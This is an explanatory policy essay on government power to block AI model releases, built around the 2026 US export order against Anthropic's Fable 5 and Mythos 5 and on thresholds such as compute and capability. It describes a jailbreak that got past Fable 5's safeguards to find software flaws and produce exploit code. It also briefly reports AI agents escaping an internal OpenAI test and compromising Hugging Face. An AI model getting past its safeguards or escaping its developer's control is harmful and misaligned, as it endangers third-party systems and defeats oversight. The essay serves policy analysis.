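# When a government may block the release of an AI model

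## What it means for a government to block a release

A government blocks the release of an AI model when it stops the developer from making the model available to other people, or makes the developer withdraw a model that people already use. These are mostly frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. They can write software, find flaws in it, and reason about biology and chemistry. Their software skills are useful both to a hospital's security team and to people trying to break into the hospital's computer systems.

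Few governments have a clear legal power to block the release of an AI model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or service. Only one binding provision, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, covers the general-purpose model underneath such services. It allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The best-known case comes from the United States, which has no comparable AI law. An export-control order in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to take its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

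Opinion on the power does not split neatly between companies and the state. Anthropic objected to that order, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it also wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in statute. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order's text, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

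### Forms of release

An AI model can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Each successive level makes the model available to more people and the release harder to reverse.

A model that only the developer's own staff use has not been released, and the developer can retrain it, switch it off or delete it. Internal use can still do damage outside the company. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke out of an internal OpenAI test onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

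A developer may then give a few chosen partners access to the model, such as security firms or operators of power and water networks. This is often the first step of a staged release, in which vetted users get the model before the public does. The developer knows who each partner is and can end their access, but it cannot take back what a partner has already obtained from the model, such as knowledge of a software flaw.

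Wider access over the internet, free or paid, comes next. The model still runs on servers that the developer controls or authorises, which makes it a closed model. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer offers the model's abilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce rules of use, monitor users and revoke access. This control also makes it easy for a state to cut off access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that customers can lose a hosted model to an administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy.

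The most open form of release is to publish the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Because every download is a complete copy, such a release has "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* puts it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

A single model can occupy two of these positions at once. Perez describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model, released to the public with filters that diverted requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers with some of the protections lifted. A decision to block therefore applies to a model in a given form, for given users. Similarly, under the definitions in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier models, publishing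 the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a released model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), and monitor accounts for misuse. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for these measures.

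A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as by presenting an attack as routine maintenance. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful ones. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It says it aims to keep narrow jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones hard to find, and catch whoever succeeds. If no company can make a perfectly resistant model, a regulator who required one could not approve any release.

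Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. Marginal uplift is the part of that increase that exceeds a stated baseline, meaning the tools, models and information available without the new model. If a would-be extortionist can get halfway to working ransomware with a search engine and last year's chatbot, only the further progress that the new model makes possible is marginal uplift.

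Much depends on what the baseline includes. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. The exclusion therefore covers information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival company's chatbot. In defending Fable 5, Anthropic used a wider baseline that included what other public models could already do.

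### Measures that go by the name of a ban

The word "ban" covers several measures, and a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

A government can block a release in advance by barring the developer from putting the model out until an official approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls this approval regulation, under which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. American regulators treat new drugs and new types of aircraft this way. The drug rule grew out of a poisoning in 1937, when a company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a liquid medicine and shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the bottles, but more than 100 people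 had died by the time they finished. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of a drug's safety before it could be sold.

In a **recall**, the government orders a model withdrawn after its release. Besides the EU power, Perez describes 2023 Chinese rules that let regulators suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct illegal content or the circumstances are serious. A recall need not be permanent. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the prohibition in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The return depended on proof of the repair rather than on a fixed date or the end of the accident inquiry.

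A government may limit access to a model by nationality or customer, leaving it available to only some people. This is milder than a recall only if the developer can tell users apart. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

A **compulsory delay** requires the developer to wait while officials test the model or defenders prepare. The developer may then release it unless someone acts to stop it. The 1938 drug law gave the regulator 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a similar proposal for AI that would require a test by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the test ran past its deadline. The institute observed that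 the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre could keep up with testing.

A government that cannot command a foreign developer can still forbid its own agencies, contractors or citizens to use the developer's model. The users must then comply, while the model remains available elsewhere. Governments can also restrict the use of a domestic company's products. The US Department of Defense, in a dispute separate from the June order, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which affects who may use its products in defence work.

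Governments sometimes restrain a release without issuing an order. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI complied and opened with a small group of partners, and about two weeks later the administration cleared a general launch. The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as optional. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review system under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. That description is legally accurate, but it leaves open what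 would have happened in practice to a company that refused.

### Trigger, ground and procedure

Any system for blocking models has to settle what brings a model under review (the trigger), what would justify refusing it (the ground), and who decides, on what evidence, for how long and with what appeal (the procedure). The table shows how the early drug law and two American measures on AI dealt with each. Rep. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Its procedural details come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office.

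| | Trigger | Ground for refusal | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified test of cyber capabilities | None | Developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding by the Secretary of Commerce; final order expires after 90 days unless renewed on a fresh finding; hearing, then courts |
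| US drug law of 1938 | Any new drug | Failure to show safety | Firm submits evidence; regulator has 60 days to refuse |

People sometimes confuse a trigger, which is a reason to examine a model, with a ground, which is a reason to block it. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations is large and expensive, which is a reason to examine it but doesn't show whether it is dangerous. According to *Certified Safe*, one of the main obstacles to approval regulation is that computing thresholds are poor at filtering out safe models. A high score on a hacking test is more direct evidence of danger, but defenders also want a tool that scores high.

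Triggers also determine which models go unreviewed. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the administration's voluntary review would exclude a class of cheaper open models, regardless of their capabilities. Outsiders cannot check which models are exempt. The administration had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns.

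The FRONTIER Act's ground is much more specific. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, or a model's escape from its developer's control. But "imminent" means only "present or impending". On a literal reading, a risk that exists today is present even if the harm is years away, so the word may restrain the Secretary less than it seems to.

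A legal ground for blocking a release is of little use in an emergency without a working procedure. Under a South Korean law that Perez examines, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown of an intelligent information service to prevent imminent harm to life or body. No dedicated institution supports this power, and Perez doubts that it could meet a real emergency. Executive Order 14409 has the opposite problem, because it includes a trigger but no ground for refusing a release. It provided no legal basis for the June order, which relied on export controls.

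### The two errors

A government can block a model that would have done no serious harm, or allow one that does. The poisoned medicine of 1937 is an example of the second error. The first is harder to identify, because nobody sees what the blocked product would have done. One candidate is the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that the US government imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. A federal judge suspended it, faulting officials for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez cites estimates of roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs lost and a 71 per cent fall in deepwater permits, though the spill may have caused part of that.

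A dangerous release and a mistaken block differ in the kind of harm they do as well as the amount. A dangerous release can kill people, and if the weights are open, the danger persists after everyone has recognised it. A mistaken block does harm every day, because defenders miss flaws they would otherwise have found and research slows, but most of that harm stops when the government lifts the block. The people harmed by a block are also hard to identify. This tempts officials to block too readily, since they will be held responsible for a disaster but seldom for a benefit that never arrived.

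How likely danger must be to justify blocking a model depends on the ratio of two losses. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the net loss from releasing it if it is, and *C* the benefit lost by blocking it if it is not. Blocking has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, any chance of danger above 1 per cent justifies blocking. If attackers would use a substitute and do four-fifths of the damage anyway, blocking averts only a fifth of *L*, and the required probability rises to nearly 5 per cent. Delaying the release briefly instead of refusing it lowers *C*, and so lowers the required probability.

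Nobody can estimate *p* from a record of past AI catastrophes, and if *L* is large enough, almost any suspicion will justify a ban under this reasoning. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in 2008, when it held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is too lenient a standard for a preliminary injunction. The formula also assumes an honest decision-maker. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could block one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family has invested, and neither *L* nor *C* accounts for that kind of harm.

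### What a ground for a ban must answer

Anyone who proposes to block a model owes answers to these questions:

- What harm do we fear, how bad would it be, and how likely is it?
- What could someone do with this model that they could not do with what they already have, and how do we know?
- Will the safeguards hold against people who are trying to get past them?
- If we let the model out and turn out to be wrong, can we take it back?
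- Will a ban prevent the harm, or will the same people use something else?
- Who loses the model's benefits, and would a milder measure do as well?
- Who has to prove all this, who checks the proof, and what would end the ban?

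## The American order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers could not use Claude Fable 5 from the night of 12 June 2026 until 1 July because of an order from the US Department of Commerce. Claude Mythos 5 went offline the same night and returned to some American organisations a few days before Fable 5 did. Anthropic gave its account in two long posts, and the administration gave its own on social media, in testimony to Congress and through officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The accounts differ on basic points, including whether Anthropic refused to fix anything.

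### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The classifiers on Fable 5, the public product, block even some cybersecurity requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations early access so they can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

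Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, but that Fable 5's safeguards keep it from giving attackers any such unique help. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's earlier warning that without the safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". The case for selling Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on the safeguards, so a report of a gap in them was bound to worry officials who had taken Anthropic's warnings seriously.

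### Friction before the release

Anthropic unveiled an early version of Mythos in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that it went first to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, in consultation with US security agencies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

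According to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted such controls before anyone reported a jailbreak.

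Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Officials nevertheless accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who said the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case. It is hard to say which duty Anthropic broke, because the order asked for voluntary cooperation and agencies had until August to create the formal process for assessing models.

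### The warning and the ultimatum

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call he had scheduled with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

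Other accounts differ on how the warning arose. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business reported that those companies, like Amazon, had found a workaround. Several independent discoveries would be stronger evidence of a weak safeguard than several calls about one discovery, but neither outlet described what the other companies had found.

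An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. in which officials cited a "national security threat", gave no details and allowed the company 90 minutes to take both products down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues then argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both products were offline by about 10 p.m.

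### What the order covered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement had no end date. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

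The order also applied inside the United States. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence too. Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by any foreign national, but the legal category of "foreign person" is slightly narrower. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a definition that excludes foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States, though it includes companies incorporated abroad. Lawyers dispute whether answering a user's prompt over the internet is an export. A customer sued over the order on 23 June.

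Under the order, American citizens could have kept using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. Checking the people who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests can also come from customers' internal tools and autonomous agents, which a foreign employee may be using. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

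That afternoon, officials had first asked for a complete withdrawal. The order demanded less, but the shutdown gave them what they had asked for.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The government has not published the Amazon report, and Amazon declined to discuss it. Anthropic wrote that the researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws it had seen demonstrated as minor and already known.

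Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration:

- **Anthropic's own models:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- **Other developers' models:** GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7

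The comparison is good evidence that nobody needed Fable 5 to find those particular flaws or get that particular piece of code. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because weak models can find easy flaws as well as strong ones can. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos but did not describe such a test. Officials told Fox Business that the technique had opened the model's full cyber abilities, but the outlet reported no example of a task that would show this.

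Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report when Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response to the report seemed "way out of line" with its contents. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also judged that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge.

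In the calls of 12 June, Anthropic's staff argued that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June the company had partly conceded the point, calling the finding "a borderline case". It explained that it sets the safeguards to block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, to leave a margin for error, and that the technique had got through to one of those tasks. The researchers had therefore got past a safeguard, but whether that gave an attacker anything useful remained in dispute.

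### The administration's account

Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as much as to its model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the export controls. Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

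David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest on-the-record account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the order after he refused. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

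People close to Anthropic deny that it refused a fix. They say the first call only demanded that the company take the model down and gave no details it could act on. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

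Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a refusal. Amodei could have declined to withdraw the product and called the jailbreak minor, but still been willing to work on it. In that case, both Sacks's view that he refused and Anthropic's denial might be fair. No recording or transcript of the calls is public.

The jailbreak also fails to explain the whole order. Amazon had tested Fable 5, but the order covered Mythos 5 as well, and the approved users of Mythos 5 already had many of the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock. Officials gave other reasons that fit Mythos 5 better:

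- **Foreign military intelligence.** Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter did not explain which military uses the models would enable.
- **Suspected Chinese access.** A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Nolan describes the same outlet's report as saying that the group had used the Amazon jailbreak, which would point to Fable 5 instead. The evidence is not public. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.
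- **Time to prepare.** An official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Officials did not see other companies' models as a comparable threat, because none was as capable as Mythos.

Each of these reasons requires a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a safeguard or cut off a suspicious customer, but it could not speed up work on the government's own systems. Since Lutnick did not say in the letter what would satisfy him, Anthropic had to find out through negotiation.

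In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave a House committee an explanation that left out Amazon. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Commerce has not published an evaluation from before the order. Officials had treated the original safeguards as inadequate, but Anthropic says the centre's researchers have since tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

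The department did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon after the shutdown that the government had not disclosed the directive, the reasons for it, or its legal basis. The text and legal basis became public within days only because reporters obtained the letter.

### How the order ended

Senior Anthropic staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that without perfect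 safeguards, Anthropic might need to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

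The government thus allowed the less protected product back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since they could check every name on the list. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another developer announced the same day that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, as the government had requested, and that it had told the government who they were.

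Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by them, meaning the chance that they would reach the wrong users. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. However, Executive Order 14409 created no power to approve or refuse a model.

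Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to its American and international Glasswing partners, but it wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access among them. Bove described the outcome as a return to the status quo, which was not quite true for Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic announced one change to Fable 5 itself and several commitments about its future conduct:

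- It trained a new classifier, working closely with the government, that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.
- It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also opened a channel for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.
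- It promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff would work alongside the government's testers.
- It promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the executive order.
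- It offered dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint work on AI security.
- It undertook to help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Some of these commitments continued Anthropic's existing work with the government. Neither side has explained which of them the administration required, and Fox Business noted on the day of the withdrawal that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds. The new classifier is the obvious explanation, but according to Anthropic's comparison, it blocked a technique whose reported results people could already get from weaker models. If that is right, the classifier removed little danger, and the promises of early access and closer cooperation may have mattered more. But if the jailbreak opened the model's full abilities, as officials believed, the classifier removed a serious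 danger and took less than three weeks to make.

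## How dangerous a model must be to be blocked

Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic set no level of safety that Fable 5 had to reach. Lawmakers and regulators elsewhere have tried to define that level in advance. Some base it on the amount of computing used in training or on what a model can do in tests. Others base it on how much harm the model is likely to cause, or how soon. A model can pass on one of these measures and fail on another.

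### The harms that count

Most American proposals deal with a short list of extreme harms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework published in June 2026, names biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of an internal test in July. Automated AI research means that AI systems build better AI systems. It injures nobody directly, but Anthropic includes it because it could make the other three dangers worse.

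Other texts list different dangers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and a model's escape from control. It also covers anything a model does without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It leaves out automated research. Executive Order 14409 deals only with cyber capabilities.

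*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, as the first bill to deal directly with automated research. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes letting government block risky training and making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both proposals concern what a model does inside the company, which a power to block only its release would not cover.

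The texts also set different thresholds for harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used "mass casualties" or $500 million. A House bill on emergency shutdowns sets it at 10 deaths or $100 million, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

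A minimum size keeps officials from blocking a model over small harms, but it can also exclude a risk with more expected deaths than one that counts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people could count, while near-certainty of an accident that kills 40 could not, even though the expected number of deaths is 10 in the first case and about 40 in the second. The harm must also come from a single incident. If extortionists used a model to attack 500 clinics separately and did $3 million of damage to each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would come near the minimum.

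### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because developers can estimate it before training begins and calculate it without running the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, although its provider may argue otherwise. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

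Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given good reason to doubt the higher figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that applied only above that threshold would have missed them, however dangerous they were. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on those estimates could think the law covered a model when it did not.

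The gap will probably widen. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the bill requires this official to consider efficiency gains, which call for a lower threshold.

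Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. This limit would not protect a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could still use export controls against such a model, as they did against Fable 5, so it might be easier to block than a model trained with more computation.

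Thresholds based on money have similar weaknesses. The House shutdown bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which is better than a fixed number, but a small company can still train a dangerous specialised model. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

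Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine. Kaplan himself called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An unnecessary test does far less harm than an unnecessary ban, so a legislature can set the compute threshold low and accept some false alarms. Anthropic's June framework would apply above 10²⁵ operations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a Senate bill, defined a covered model as one above 10²⁶ operations. In case compute became outdated, it required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to that definition, based on capabilities, at least every two years.

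### Measured capability

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in a test, such as breaking into a simulated company network or planning the steps of a laboratory procedure. Test results are better evidence of danger than the size of the training run, because a capability threshold would cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking but not a large one that isn't.

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's summary, suggests that this could mark a move away from the government's earlier reliance on compute thresholds. Keeping the benchmark secret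 makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically for the test, and also makes the score harder to dispute.

A high score alone cannot justify a ban, because cybersecurity defenders also want high-scoring models. Another section of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

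How dangerous a particular release would be depends on who can use the model and whether its safeguards hold, and a test of the underlying model measures neither. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would get the same score if tested without their safeguards. A capability test can show that a model would be dangerous if misused, but someone still has to judge how likely that misuse is.

OpenAI has proposed limits on a much more general kind of capability. In November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it in steps. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two suggested using chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's idea of measuring progress by perplexity.

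Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If the *n* pieces of text that actually appear had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

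Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it can show small improvements long after a model has answered every question on an ordinary exam correctly. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

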